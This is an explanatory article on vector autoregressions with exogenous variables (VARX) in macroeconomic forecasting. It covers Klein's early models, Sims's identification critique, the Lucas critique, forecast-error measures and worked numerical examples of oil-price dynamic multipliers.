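# Vector autoregression with exogenous variables in macroeconomic forecasting

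## The models, terms and error measures a reader needs

A vector autoregression, or VAR, is a statistical model that forecasts several economic series together, each from the recent past of all of them. A central bank might use one to forecast inflation, unemployment and the interest rate over the next two years. A vector autoregression with exogenous variables, or VARX, adds series that help with the forecast but that the model does not explain, such as the world oil price in a model of a small country. Sims's *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) brought VARs into macroeconomics as an alternative to the very large models of the time, whose assumptions he called incredible. VARs were used almost everywhere in empirical macroeconomics by 2011, when Sims shared the economics prize with Thomas Sargent (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Empirical Macroeconomics*, 2011, the background paper to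 the prize).

### The large models

The older tradition began with Jan Tinbergen, whose 1939 model of the United States had 48 equations, and by the 1960s its leading figure was Lawrence Klein. Klein's smallest model shows what the equations looked like. Klein Model I, published in 1950, has six equations and covers the American economy between the wars. Renfro (2009), in *Building and Using a Small Macroeconometric Model*, reproduces Klein's original estimates, which Klein worked out on a desktop calculating machine. The consumption equation is

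C = 16.78 + 0.80W + 0.02Π + 0.23Π₋₁

where C is consumption, W is total wages, Π is this year's profits and Π₋₁ is last year's, all in billions of 1934 dollars. An extra dollar of wages goes with 80 cents of extra consumption. An extra dollar of profits goes with 2 cents this year and 23 cents next year. Two more estimated equations explain investment and private wages, and the other three are accounting identities, which hold exactly and need no estimating.

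None of these equations can be solved alone, because consumption depends on wages and profits, wages and profits depend on output, and output includes consumption. Such a model is called a simultaneous-equation model because its solution is the set of values that satisfies every equation at once.

Klein's model determines six variables in this way: output, consumption, investment, private wages, profits and the capital stock. These are endogenous variables, which the model explains and forecasts. Klein supplied four others from outside the model: government non-wage spending, public wages, business taxes and the calendar year. These are exogenous variables, which the model uses but does not explain. From here on, k is the number of endogenous variables, collected in a list y, and m is the number of exogenous variables, collected in a list x.

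Later models kept this design and grew. The Brookings model of the United States had 219 equations and more than 100 exogenous variables, according to Christ's 1960s encyclopedia entry *Econometric Models, Aggregate*. The Federal Reserve's model, known as FRB-MIT or MPS, was smaller. Its first working version had about 60 behavioural equations, which describe what households, firms or banks do, according to *The Evolution of Macro Models at the Federal Reserve Board* by Brayton, Levin and colleagues (1997). Sims counted over 90 exogenous variables in one version, including farm prices, the price of imported raw materials, exports and federal spending.

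The Commerce Department's model had a similar list of exogenous variables. Green, Liebenberg and Hirsch (1972), in *Short- and Long-Term Simulations with the OBE Econometric Model*, describe 56 estimated equations that took government purchases, exports, population, tax rates and the Federal Reserve's discount rate as given. The exogenous variables were mostly things that policymakers set or things that happened abroad or outside the economy.

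### Structural and reduced form

Christ calls equations like Klein's structural because each describes a definite part of the economy, such as consumer behaviour or the tax laws. Sims's definition is stricter, and it is the one that matters for policy. He defines a structure as whatever stays fixed when policy changes, so a structural model is one whose equations are meant to describe behaviour that policy changes do not alter.

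The textbook example is the market for a farm product. Suppose that demand and supply are

Demand: Q = −P + 2x₁ + v₁

Supply: Q = 3P + 4x₂ + v₂

Here Q is quantity and P is price, the two endogenous variables. Buyers' income x₁ and rainfall x₂ are exogenous. The terms v₁ and v₂ are random disturbances, and the numbers are invented. Setting demand equal to supply and solving gives

P = 0.5x₁ − x₂ + (v₁ − v₂)/4

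Q = 1.5x₁ + x₂ + (3v₁ + v₂)/4

This second pair is the reduced form. Each endogenous variable now stands alone on the left, with no endogenous variable of the same date on the right. (In a model with lags, past values of the endogenous variables would appear on the right as well.)

The difference matters for estimation. A regression of quantity on price will not recover the demand curve, because a surge in demand, v₁, raises both price and quantity, and the regression mixes this with the effect of price on the quantity demanded. If income and rainfall are unrelated to the disturbances, a researcher can estimate the reduced form by ordinary regression and use it to calculate the slopes of the supply and demand curves. A one-unit rise in income raises quantity by 1.5 and price by 0.5. Since income does not enter the supply equation, these changes lie along the supply curve, whose slope is therefore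 1.5/0.5 = 3. The effects of rainfall give the slope of the demand curve in the same way.

The assumptions that let us work backwards like this are called identification. Here, they are that rainfall does not affect demand and income does not affect supply. If buyers also respond to rainfall, we can no longer recover the slope of the demand curve, but the reduced form is as easy to estimate as before.

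The reduced form is enough for forecasting. The forecaster puts in values for the exogenous variables, sets the disturbances to zero and calculates the forecast. A forecast made under an assumed future path for some variables is a conditional forecast. In Christ's example, a model predicts that national income will grow by 7 per cent if the government cuts tax rates by a tenth, and by 4 per cent if it leaves them unchanged.

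### The vector autoregression

A VAR looks like a reduced form with no exogenous variables left in it. Take two series, inflation π and the unemployment rate u, and let each depend on the previous quarter's value of both:

πₜ = c₁ + a₁₁πₜ₋₁ + a₁₂uₜ₋₁ + e₁ₜ

uₜ = c₂ + a₂₁πₜ₋₁ + a₂₂uₜ₋₁ + e₂ₜ

This is a VAR(1), because it reaches back one period. The c's are constants, the a's are coefficients to estimate and the e's are errors. With k variables and p lags the same thing in matrix notation is a VAR(p):

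yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + A₂yₜ₋₂ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Each A is a square table of k rows and k columns. The VARX adds terms in x to the right-hand side.

A forecaster can estimate the model one equation at a time by least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. The variables on the right-hand side are all past values, so the problem with price and quantity does not arise. Estimating the equations jointly would give the same coefficients, because every equation has the same variables on its right-hand side. Christiano (2012), in *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions*, notes that the data determine the coefficients and the variances and covariances of the errors without any identifying assumption, and that most forecasting needs nothing more.

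To forecast several periods ahead, the forecaster iterates. Suppose that least squares gave these equations (again with invented numbers):

πₜ = 1.4 + 0.8πₜ₋₁ − 0.2uₜ₋₁

uₜ = 0.3 + 0.1πₜ₋₁ + 0.9uₜ₋₁

If inflation is now 4 per cent and unemployment 5 per cent, the forecast for next quarter is 3.6 and 5.2. Feeding those two numbers back into the model gives 3.24 and 5.34 for the quarter after. Repeating this step gives forecasts for later quarters, which eventually settle at 2 and 5, the long-run averages that these coefficients imply.

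They settle because this system is stationary. A stationary series has a mean and variance that do not change over time, and the relation between its values at two dates depends only on how far apart the dates are. The effect of a surprise fades over time. The price level is not stationary, since it drifts upward for decades, so forecasters often convert such a series into a growth rate before modelling it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a VAR with enough lags can approximate any process that is stationary in this sense, so the form is less restrictive than it looks.

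A VAR has many coefficients to estimate. Each of the k equations has p lags of all k variables, so there are kp lag coefficients per equation and k²p in all, before counting the constants. Sims's system had six variables (money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices) and four quarterly lags. It therefore had 24 lag coefficients in each equation and 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 in all, estimated from American data for 1949 to 1975. Doubling the number of variables would have quadrupled the total. For nine variables and four lags, Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, count 333 coefficients, including nine constants.

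An innovation is the part of a variable that the model did not predict one period ahead, the e in the equations above. Sims's "money innovation", for example, is the part of the money supply not predicted by past values of all the variables in the system. Innovations in different equations usually move together, so an innovation in the interest rate is not necessarily an independent policy decision. Part of it may be the central bank's response to news about output in the same quarter. A structural shock is an innovation, or a combination of innovations, to which economists have assigned an economic cause.

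The other term is Granger causality, named after the econometrician Clive Granger. One variable Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other, given the past of the other variables in the model. The usual test is of the hypothesis that all the lags of the first variable have zero coefficients in the second variable's equation. In a three-variable VAR on American data for 1960 to 2000, Stock and Watson found that unemployment helped to predict inflation (p-value 0.02), but the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate, did not (p-value 0.27). A p-value of 0.02 means that lags with no predictive value would look at least this useful only about 2 per cent of the time.

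The word "causality" misleads people. Christiano cites a model of Sargent's in which money drives inflation but does not Granger-cause it, because of how the central bank sets policy. Whether one variable Granger-causes another also depends on which other variables are in the model. Sims found in 1972 that money Granger-caused output in a two-variable system, but later found that the effect vanished when he added the interest rate.

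### Scoring the forecasts

A model with enough coefficients can fit almost any past data, so forecasters judge it on data that were not used to estimate it. The cleanest way is to publish forecasts and later compare them with the outcomes. Users of the Klein-Goldberger model, a 1955 successor to Klein's early work, and of its later versions published a forecast of the next year's real output every November from 1952. Christ lists the errors for 1953 to 1962. Seven of the ten forecasts came within 0.7 per cent of the actual figure. The other three were too low, by 6.4 per cent for 1955, 4.0 per cent for 1959 and 1.6 per cent for 1960.

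The standard summary of such a list is the root mean squared forecast error, or RMSFE. Square each error, take the average, then take the square root:

RMSFE = √[(1/n) × Σ(actual − forecast)²]

For these ten forecasts the RMSFE is about 2.5 per cent, while the average size of the errors, ignoring sign, is about 1.5 per cent. The RMSFE is higher because squaring gives large misses extra weight. Two years, 1955 and 1959, account for nearly all of the total squared error. Without them the RMSFE would be about 0.7 per cent.

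Collecting forecasts in real time takes years, so most studies simulate the process on past data. In a typical example, Stock and Watson estimated their VAR on data from 1960 to a date in the mid-1980s and forecast two, four and eight quarters ahead. They then added one quarter of data, estimated the model again and made new forecasts, repeating these steps to the end of 2000. Economists call this a pseudo out-of-sample design, because no forecast uses later observations but the researcher makes all the forecasts afterwards.

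An RMSFE means little alone because some series are harder to forecast than others, so forecasters usually divide it by the RMSFE of a simple benchmark. A ratio below 1 means the model beat the benchmark, and 0.90 means its RMSFE was 10 per cent smaller. Stock and Watson used two benchmarks: a random walk, which forecasts no change, and an autoregression, which forecasts each series from its own past alone. The ratios below are calculated from their published errors.

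| Series | Quarters ahead | VAR's RMSFE | Ratio to random walk | Ratio to autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Inflation | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment | 2 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Unemployment | 8 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Interest rate | 2 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Interest rate | 8 | 1.70 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Whether a model's forecasts look accurate can depend on the benchmark. The VAR's unemployment forecasts for two quarters ahead were 15 per cent better than a random walk's but 4 per cent worse than the autoregression's.

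That 4 per cent is the difference between 0.29 and 0.28, which might well be luck. The usual way to check is the Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. Its statistic is the average, across dates, of one model's squared error minus the other's, divided by the standard error of that average. If the two models are equally accurate, the statistic should roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±1.96 counts as significant at the 5 per cent level.

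The standard error has to account for overlap between forecasts. When forecasts for eight quarters ahead are made every quarter, one recession can cause large errors in several consecutive forecasts. Sixteen years contain only eight separate two-year periods, so even a large difference in accuracy between two models may not be statistically significant. The normal distribution can also be inappropriate for the test when one model contains the other as a special case, as a VAR contains an autoregression, so researchers often use adjusted tests.

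Statistical agencies revise their figures after publishing them. The first estimate of US GDP for a quarter comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and revisions continue for years. A data vintage is the set of figures as published at a given date. In a study on real-time data, the model uses only the vintage that a forecaster would have had at each forecast date. A study on revised data uses the latest figures throughout, which is easier but can make the model look more accurate than it would have been in real time. Stock and Watson acknowledge that they used revised data for inflation and unemployment. Interest rates are not subject to such revisions. Researchers using real-time data must still choose which figures to compare the forecasts with, since a forecast can be close to the first published figure and far from the final one.

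Exogenous variables can also give a model information that no forecaster had. Green and colleagues tested the Commerce Department model on data revised through June 1968, and in every simulation they set the exogenous variables to their actual values. The simulation errors therefore measure how well the equations worked when government purchases, exports and the other exogenous variables were already known, whereas a forecaster at the time would have had to guess them too.

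## Sims's argument against the identification of large macroeconomic models

Sims objected to how the builders of the large models arrived at structural equations, not to how well the models forecast. A model with 60 or 200 equations needs many identifying assumptions like the farm example's assumption that rainfall does not affect demand. Sims thought that most of them were false, and that nobody should take seriously a claim to have identified such a model. Economists could have repaired any one of the faults he found, but he thought repairing all of them together was impossible in the short run.

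### Variables left out of equations

Model builders usually chose the variables for each equation separately, first for consumption, then for housing, and so on. Each list looked sensible by itself. But the same households make all these spending decisions out of one budget, so anything that changes their spending on housing changes what they have left for everything else.

Sims illustrated the point with the demand for meat and the demand for shoes. An economist who studies only the meat market can reasonably ignore the price of shoes, and might add a variable for Easter in places where many people buy ham for Easter dinner. But if economists join many such equations into a model of the whole economy, these shortcuts can together imply household behaviour that nobody would defend. In principle, any variable that appears in one household equation belongs in all of them. Sims applied this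 to consumption, labour supply, housing and the demand for financial assets. Where a large model had very different variables in these equations, he thought the builder had chosen them using intuitive psychology and sociology, and little economic theory.

Sims accepted some exclusions. Weather affects the supply of grain but hardly affects demand, while the age and ethnic mix of the population affects demand but hardly affects supply. Such cases are few compared with the number of equations in a large model, and the exclusions are harder to defend if prices adjust slowly. A firm that cannot find enough workers at the going wage hires as many as it can get, so whatever affects people's willingness to work also affects the firm's hiring.

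Sims credited the general argument, by then twenty years old, to Ta-Chung Liu. In *Underidentification, Structural Estimation, and Forecasting*, Liu (1960) argued that, according to economic theory, each equation should include many more variables than it did in existing models. The structural equations were therefore probably underidentified, meaning that the data could not determine their coefficients. Liu suspected that published estimates looked reasonable only because the errors from omitting different variables had cancelled out. He also concluded that reduced forms estimated by least squares would probably forecast best, which is close to the case for a VAR.

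Economists could answer this with *On the Cost of Approximate Specification in Simultaneous Equation Estimation* (Fisher, 1961), which showed that the assumptions need not be exactly true, because good approximations give good results in large samples. In the farm example, the true slope of the demand curve is −1, and we recovered it by assuming that rainfall has no effect on demand. If rainfall does affect demand, with a coefficient of 0.1, the same calculation gives a slope of −1.10, which is close enough for most purposes. If the coefficient is 1, it gives −2.33. Fisher's answer therefore works when the model builder has grounds for thinking that the omitted effects are small. There are such grounds for the supply of grain and the weather, but I doubt that anyone could have produced them for most of the zeros in a 200-equation model.

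### Lags and exogenous variables

To estimate an equation with endogenous variables on its right-hand side, an economist needs instruments, which are variables that move those endogenous variables but do not appear in the equation. For example, rainfall moves the price of a crop but does not appear in the demand equation. The order condition requires at least as many instruments as there are endogenous variables on the right-hand side.

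Past values seemed to be an easy source of instruments. Suppose a consumption equation contains this quarter's income and last quarter's. Income from two quarters ago appears elsewhere in the model, so the builder counts it as an instrument. The econometrician Denis Sargan had found that this was generally legitimate, even when an equation's errors were correlated over time.

Michio Hatanaka showed in 1975 that Sargan's result holds only if the model builder knows the exact lag lengths in advance, which nobody does. For example, income from two quarters ago may well affect consumption directly, and if it does, it cannot serve as an instrument. Under Hatanaka's criterion, extra lags of the same variable no longer count toward identification, and past values of endogenous variables cannot replace exogenous ones. Each endogenous variable on the right-hand side needs a strictly exogenous variable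 from elsewhere in the model, one that the rest of the system does not influence at any date.

Sims accepted dropping statistically insignificant lags to get better estimates. But this is part of estimating the model, so a model builder cannot also cite the insignificance of longer lags as the prior knowledge that identification requires.

The Federal Reserve's FRB-MIT model would probably have passed Hatanaka's test if its list of exogenous variables were accepted. Most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables, so the more than 90 that its builders classed as exogenous offered plenty of instruments. Sims objected that many of the 90, perhaps most, were classed that way by default. Explaining farm prices or exports, for example, would have taken a great deal of work on subjects that did not much interest the builders. That is a good reason for leaving a variable unexplained,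 but the American economy may still affect it, as when a boom in the United States raises the world price of copper.

Other variables, such as federal spending and the Federal Reserve's discount rate, were treated as exogenous because policymakers set them. But a central bank that raises its discount rate when inflation rises is reacting to the economy, so the rate is partly endogenous.

Sims thought that if someone went through the list of 90 variables carefully and tested the doubtful cases, identification might well fail, and at best it would be weak. Weak identification means that the remaining exogenous variables explain so little of the movement in the endogenous ones that the structural estimates have very large sampling errors. Sims's view was a judgement, since he did not go through the list himself and his own statistical tests used a much smaller model.

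### Expectations

Even the good exclusions become doubtful once people look ahead. Americans who read about a frost in Brazil may buy extra coffee before the price goes up, so Brazilian weather can affect demand as well as supply, even though it has no effect on how much Americans like coffee. The same thing can happen in any market where people can act early on news.

The theory of rational expectations offered a solution by assuming that people make the best forecasts they can from the information they have. Brazilian weather then affects American demand only to the extent that it helps predict the price of coffee, and this restriction may be enough to identify the demand equation again. Sims acknowledged this but thought expectations caused a deeper problem.

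Suppose that half of any deviation of a product's price from normal remains in the next quarter. If the price is 4 above normal today, firms expect it to be 2 above normal next quarter and 1 above normal the quarter after that. Firm A hires one extra worker for each unit by which it expects next quarter's price to exceed normal. Firm B hires two extra workers for each unit by which it expects the price two quarters from now to exceed normal. Both firms hire two extra workers, and they would hire the same number as each other whatever today's price was, so we cannot tell from data on prices and hiring which rule a firm follows.

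Sims proved a more general result in continuous time. For a wide class of stationary price series, two very different patterns of response to expected future prices can fit the data almost equally well. Responses to past prices do not have this problem, because past prices vary in many different ways while forecasts of future prices tend to move together.

Economic theory can sometimes help by linking the responses to future and past prices. In Sims's example of a firm buying capital equipment, the two responses are mirror images if the interest rate and depreciation rate are both zero, but not if the rates are realistic. If the price also follows the simple pattern above, even an economist who already knows the interest rate cannot recover the structural coefficients.

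### Why the models could still forecast

Sims still called the large models useful for forecasting and policy analysis. He argued that neither usually requires structural identification.

We can see why by adding a tax of t per unit to the farm market. Buyers pay P and sellers keep P − t, so the supply equation becomes Q = 3(P − t) + 4x₂ + v₂. Solving the two equations as before shows that quantity falls by 0.75 for each unit of tax. If the government has never taxed this product, a forecaster needs the slopes of both curves to calculate this effect. But if the tax has gone up and down in the past for reasons unrelated to the market, the forecaster can regress quantity on the tax and the other exogenous variables, and the coefficient on the tax will be about −0.75.

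If a policy variable really is exogenous and the proposed change is another movement in that variable, the reduced form is itself structural in Sims's sense. Sims thought most policy analysis with large models was of this kind, since analysts asked what would happen if spending or the money supply were higher, not if one of the model's equations changed.

Sims knew that the condition is hard to meet, because policymakers who respond systematically to the economy make their policy variables endogenous. He still thought that some policy variables were close enough to exogenous, and that careful historical work could sometimes separate the part of a policy change that reacted to events from the part that did not.

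The false restrictions also distort the reduced form, but this need not make the forecasts worse. Suppose that a variable's true coefficient is 0.05 and that the available data can only estimate it with a standard error of 0.2. Setting the coefficient to zero produces an error of only 0.05, while the estimate will typically be off by much more. A large model has very many possible coefficients like this, so leaving most of them out can improve the forecasts. Restrictions that are badly wrong tend to spoil the model's fit, and model builders remove them. Christiano describes this as Sims's conjecture about why the old models forecast tolerably well despite their assumptions.

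The restrictions were a bigger problem when economists wanted to test theories. If a theory fails a test in a model full of false restrictions, the restrictions may be the cause. Sims thought this was why economists testing a theory about the whole economy usually worked with one or two equations and ignored the large models.

### The Lucas critique

The best-known objection to policy analysis with these models concerns what happens after the policy changes. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued in 1976 that a model could describe the past perfectly and still give the wrong answer about a new policy. He wrote the standard model as

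yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x contains policy and other exogenous variables, ε is a random shock and θ is a list of coefficients. To evaluate a policy, economists chose a path for x and calculated the resulting path for y, keeping θ fixed. But θ describes the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend on what they expect x to be in the future. A new policy changes what they should expect, and so it changes θ.

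The two firms in the hiring example show how this can happen. They behave identically as long as half of each price deviation survives into the next quarter. Suppose a new policy raises that share to nine-tenths. When the price is 4 above normal, Firm A now hires 3.6 extra workers on average and Firm B hires 6.48. A regression on the old data would have predicted 2 for both.

Lucas's most influential example was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. In his model, firms produce more than usual when prices rise by more than they expected, because each firm partly mistakes general inflation for a rise in the relative price of its own product. Suppose that output exceeds its trend by 0.5 per cent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation, and that people have come to expect 2 per cent. The data will show that output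 is higher when inflation is above 2. An economist who takes this as a fixed relation will predict that permanent inflation of 6 per cent keeps output 2 per cent above trend. Once people expect 6 per cent, however, output goes back to trend. (The 0.5 may change as well. If the general price level becomes more erratic, firms learn to read less into a rise in their own price.)

Lucas also tried to find out how large such errors might be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much an investment tax credit would raise firms' spending on equipment, in effect treating the credit as permanent once introduced. But firms will hurry to invest if they expect a credit to disappear. Lucas calculated that if a credit was typically off for five years and then on for one, its effect would be about 4.5 times what Hall and Jorgenson's assumption implied. He thought a better treatment of delays in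 investment would reduce the figure somewhat, but the error would still be large.

Lucas exempted short-term forecasting from this criticism and praised it. He noticed that successful forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted the constants when recent errors had all gone in one direction. These habits let a model follow slow changes in behaviour without explaining them, which is enough to forecast the next few quarters. He concluded that accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a new policy.

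Sims conceded that if choosing a policy means choosing a rule for how the government will respond to events, then economists need a model of how expectations respond to the rule, and a reduced form is not enough. But he thought policymakers seldom make that kind of choice and mostly compare projections. A central bank that already aims for stable prices might project inflation under different interest rates and pick the rate that gives the best result. The bank could in theory publish a complete formula linking its interest rate to every past event, but the formula would be complicated and would change whenever the bank learned something new about the economy. It is simpler to state the objective and make new projections each quarter. Sims argued that a reduced form estimated on past data can supply these projections because the bank is only carrying out its existing policy.

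Lucas had considered this sort of defence and rejected it, because some policies change behaviour immediately. A temporary surcharge on income tax, for example, makes people spend a larger share of what is left, since they expect their income to recover. A model estimated on permanent tax changes will therefore mispredict even the next few quarters. I think Sims has the stronger argument for routine decisions about interest rates and Lucas for anything the government has not done before, though much policy falls somewhere between.

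Academic macroeconomists sided with Lucas. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, wrote that among them the conventional methods had been both attacked and discredited. Another response was to keep the large models but change how people in them form expectations. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* presents a method for this and simulates different rates of money growth in versions of the FRB-MIT model and a smaller model from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

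### The six-variable study

Sims's alternative was to treat every variable as endogenous, estimate the reduced form without restrictions from economic theory, and only then test theories against it. He estimated his six-variable system this way for the United States and for West Germany (1958 to 1976). A test against eight lags supported his choice of four, and each equation included a time trend. The German data were rougher because West Germany published output figures only twice a year for much of the period, and Sims used monthly industrial production to estimate the quarterly figures.

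A system like this lets us test assumptions that the builders of the large models took for granted. If a group of variables is exogenous to the rest, the rest should not Granger-cause it. Economists who estimated wage and price equations usually assumed that output and unemployment were exogenous in this sense, and some had begun to add money to this group. Sims tested both assumptions, as well as whether output, unemployment and relative prices, such as the real wage, were exogenous to money and the general price level. The table gives the p-values.

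| Variables assumed exogenous to the rest | United States | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Output and unemployment | 0.003 | below 0.01 (indirect test) |
| Output, unemployment and money | 0.21 | below 0.01 |
| Output, unemployment and relative prices | below 0.001 | about 0.01 |

Five of the six results reject exogeneity. The American data are compatible with output, unemployment and money forming an exogenous group, so an American wage equation that included money might have been acceptable. Sims's estimated equations also differed from the usual ones. Unemployment had little effect on wages, although the Phillips curve literature had put it at the centre of wage equations, and it had some effect on prices. Money directly affected wages but not prices.

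The last row of the table is evidence against the simplest version of a theory that was influential at the time. In that version, only unexpected changes in money affect output, and they account for nearly all booms and recessions. Past money should then not help predict output once we know output's own past, but it did in both countries. A supporter could still defend the theory by assuming that other, unexplained shocks cause much of the business cycle, but then controlling the money supply would do little to prevent recessions.

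Each equation had 24 lag coefficients and the American sample had only about 100 quarters, so the p-values from these tests, which rely on large-sample theory, are not very reliable. Sims adjusted the test statistics to make rejection harder, but he warned that a few unusually large errors could make it easier. I would not put much weight on the difference between p-values of 0.01 and 0.05, but the strongest rejections would probably survive.

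Sims tested whether the equations were stable over time by splitting the sample at several dates. Splitting it at 1965 made no significant difference in either country, but splitting it at 1971 did, with a p-value of 0.003 for West Germany and below 0.0001 for the United States. Most of the change was in the import-price equation. For the other five equations, the p-values were 0.15 and 0.07. Sims had chosen 1971 because American price controls began then, but the main cause of the change appeared to be the commodity boom of 1973 and 1974.

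Sims could not treat import prices as exogenous, because other variables in the system strongly affected them in every period he looked at. But the equation that described those effects kept changing. He left it out when testing hypotheses and put it back in when tracing the effects of shocks. The builders of FRB-MIT had avoided needing such an equation by treating the price of imported raw materials as exogenous, but someone then had to supply a forecast of that price.

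The study did not show that a VAR could forecast better than a large model. Sims said that models of his kind still had a long way to go before they could compete on forecasting and policy projection. His contained only one policy variable, and he expected that even a six-variable model would forecast better with some method of restraining its 144 lag coefficients.

### Which premises still hold

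The point about omitted variables has held up well. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* (Hendry, Lu and Mizon, 2001) describes four different structural models that all agree exactly with the same reduced form. Each has more restrictions than it needs for identification and would pass the usual tests of them, so passing those tests does not show that a structure is the right one. Hendry and colleagues suggest using structural breaks, such as a change in policy, because a false structure is likely to shift when the economy does. The commodity boom that spoiled Sims's import-price equation is the sort of event that could help.

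Hatanaka's criterion still applies to anyone who needs instruments and does not know the lag lengths. It matters less to a forecaster, who does not need instruments when every right-hand-side variable is a past value.

Later work has strengthened the argument about expectations. In *The Identification Problem for Linear Rational Expectations Models*, Al-Sadoon and Zwiernik (2019) proved in very general form that the data cannot determine how the present depends on expectations of the future unless the economist adds further restrictions. In their simplest example, one variable depends on its own past and expected future, and the solution looks just like that of a model without expectations. If the shocks are also unrelated over time, the coefficient on expectations drops out of the solution, so no amount of data can reveal it. *Publish and Perish* (2019) points to several other published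 models with the same defect. According to Al-Sadoon and Zwiernik, economists who estimated such models largely ignored the problem for decades, until Fabio Canova and Luca Sala drew attention to it in 2009.

Christiano notes that Sims regarded a credible structural model as the ideal tool for forecasting, and proposed VARs because nobody yet had such a model.

Of Sims's objections, the one about exogenous variables depends most on the country and the variable. Sims objected to treating variables as exogenous without a good reason, but sometimes there is one. The United States is large enough to affect the world price of oil, so an American model that treats the price as exogenous is open to his objection. New Zealand is too small to affect it, so a forecaster there can reasonably take the price as given.

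## How exogenous variables enter a vector autoregression

A forecaster in New Zealand who takes the world oil price as given can add it to the right-hand side of every equation in a VAR, without writing an equation for the oil price itself. The result is a VARX(p,s), where p is the number of lags of the endogenous variables and s is the number of lags of the exogenous ones:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + B₁xₜ₋₁ + … + Bₛxₜ₋ₛ + eₜ

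Here yₜ (the k endogenous variables), the constants c and the coefficient tables A are the same as in the VAR, and xₜ contains the values of the m exogenous variables at date t. Each B has k rows, one per equation, and m columns, one per exogenous variable. If the oil price is the only exogenous variable, B₁ is a single column, and each number in it is the effect of last period's oil price on one endogenous variable, with everything else on the right-hand side held fixed. The errors in eₜ average zero and are unrelated from one date to the next. If every B is zero, the model is an ordinary VAR(p).

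In *VARX-L*, Nicholson, Matteson and Bien (2017) include only past values of the exogenous variables, x. The SAS manual page *Vector Autoregressive Model with Exogenous Variables* also includes the current value, in a term B₀xₜ. A VARX(1,0) therefore contains the current x in the SAS manual but no x in Nicholson and colleagues' notation.

Including the current value of x is useful when x acts quickly, as the oil price does on petrol prices. But the forecaster then has to assume next period's oil price to make even the first forecast. If the model includes only lagged values, the first forecast uses known oil prices, and the forecaster needs assumptions only from the second forecast onward.

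In the lagged-only form, each equation has one constant, kp coefficients on past y and ms coefficients on past x, so the whole model has k(1 + kp + ms) coefficients, including the constants. With three endogenous variables, two exogenous variables and four lags of each, the total is 3 × (1 + 12 + 8) = 63. Adding the current values of x would bring the total to 69.

As in a VAR without exogenous variables, the forecaster estimates each equation by least squares. Each endogenous variable is regressed on a constant, the lags of all the endogenous variables, and the exogenous variables. The earliest observations serve only as lags.

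In SAS's example, the endogenous variables are General Electric's investment, capital stock and share value, and the exogenous variables are the investment and capital stock of its rival Westinghouse. The data cover 20 years, and using one lag leaves 19 for estimating the six coefficients in each equation. An extra dollar of investment by Westinghouse is associated with an extra $1.69 by General Electric in the same year, with a standard error of 0.54. The regression can be estimated even if General Electric's investment influences Westinghouse's, so the output does not show whether a variable has been wrongly classed as exogenous. For systems too large for least squares, Nicholson and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the coefficients.

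### An oil-price example

Suppose that annual data for a small oil-importing country give these two equations (the numbers are invented):

gₜ = 1.0 + 0.5gₜ₋₁ − 0.2πₜ₋₁ − 0.02xₜ

πₜ = 0.5 + 0.1gₜ₋₁ + 0.7πₜ₋₁ + 0.05xₜ

Here g is output growth and π is inflation, both in per cent, and x is the percentage change in the world oil price. Only the current value of x appears, so this is a VARX(1,0) in SAS notation. A 10 per cent rise in the oil price lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points and raises inflation by 0.5 percentage points in the same year.

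Growth and inflation are both 2 per cent now. If the oil price rises by 10 per cent next year, the forecast for growth is 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.40, and the forecast for inflation is 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 2.60. If oil then stays at its new price, x is zero in the second year and the forecasts are 1.18 and 2.46. The table compares this path with one on which the oil price never changes. (The differences come from unrounded figures.)

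| Year | Growth, oil up 10% in year 1 | Growth, oil unchanged | Difference | Inflation, oil up 10% in year 1 | Inflation, oil unchanged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.60 | −0.20 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.38 | −0.20 | 2.46 | 2.13 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.26 | −0.17 | 2.34 | 2.13 | 0.21 |

Growth is also 0.2 points lower in the second year, although the oil price has stopped rising. Half of the first year's shortfall carries over, which accounts for 0.1 points. The extra half point of inflation accounts for the other 0.1 points, because each point of inflation lowers the next year's growth by 0.2 points.

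### Dynamic multipliers

The model is linear, so the differences in the table would be the same from any starting point. Dividing them by 10 gives the effects of a 1 per cent rise in the oil price, which economists call dynamic multipliers. Stata's manual entry for *irf* defines a dynamic multiplier as the impact over time of a unit increase in an exogenous variable. An impulse response is the corresponding path after a shock to an endogenous variable.

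To find the multipliers directly, write the two equations together as yₜ = c + Ayₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ + eₜ and use the same equation to replace yₜ₋₁:

yₜ = c + Ac + A²yₜ₋₂ + Bxₜ + ABxₜ₋₁ + eₜ + Aeₜ₋₁

The effect of x is therefore B in the same year and AB a year later. Another substitution gives A²B for the year after that, and so on. The software manual page *Dynamic Multipliers* calls the entries of B impact multipliers and those of AB interim multipliers. In the example,

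B = (−0.02, 0.05)

AB = (0.5 × −0.02 − 0.2 × 0.05, 0.1 × −0.02 + 0.7 × 0.05) = (−0.02, 0.033)

A²B = (−0.0166, 0.0211)

A model with more lags needs a slightly longer rule. If Mⱼ is the multiplier after j periods, then

Mⱼ = Bⱼ + A₁Mⱼ₋₁ + … + AₚMⱼ₋ₚ

where M is zero for negative j and Bⱼ is zero once j exceeds s.

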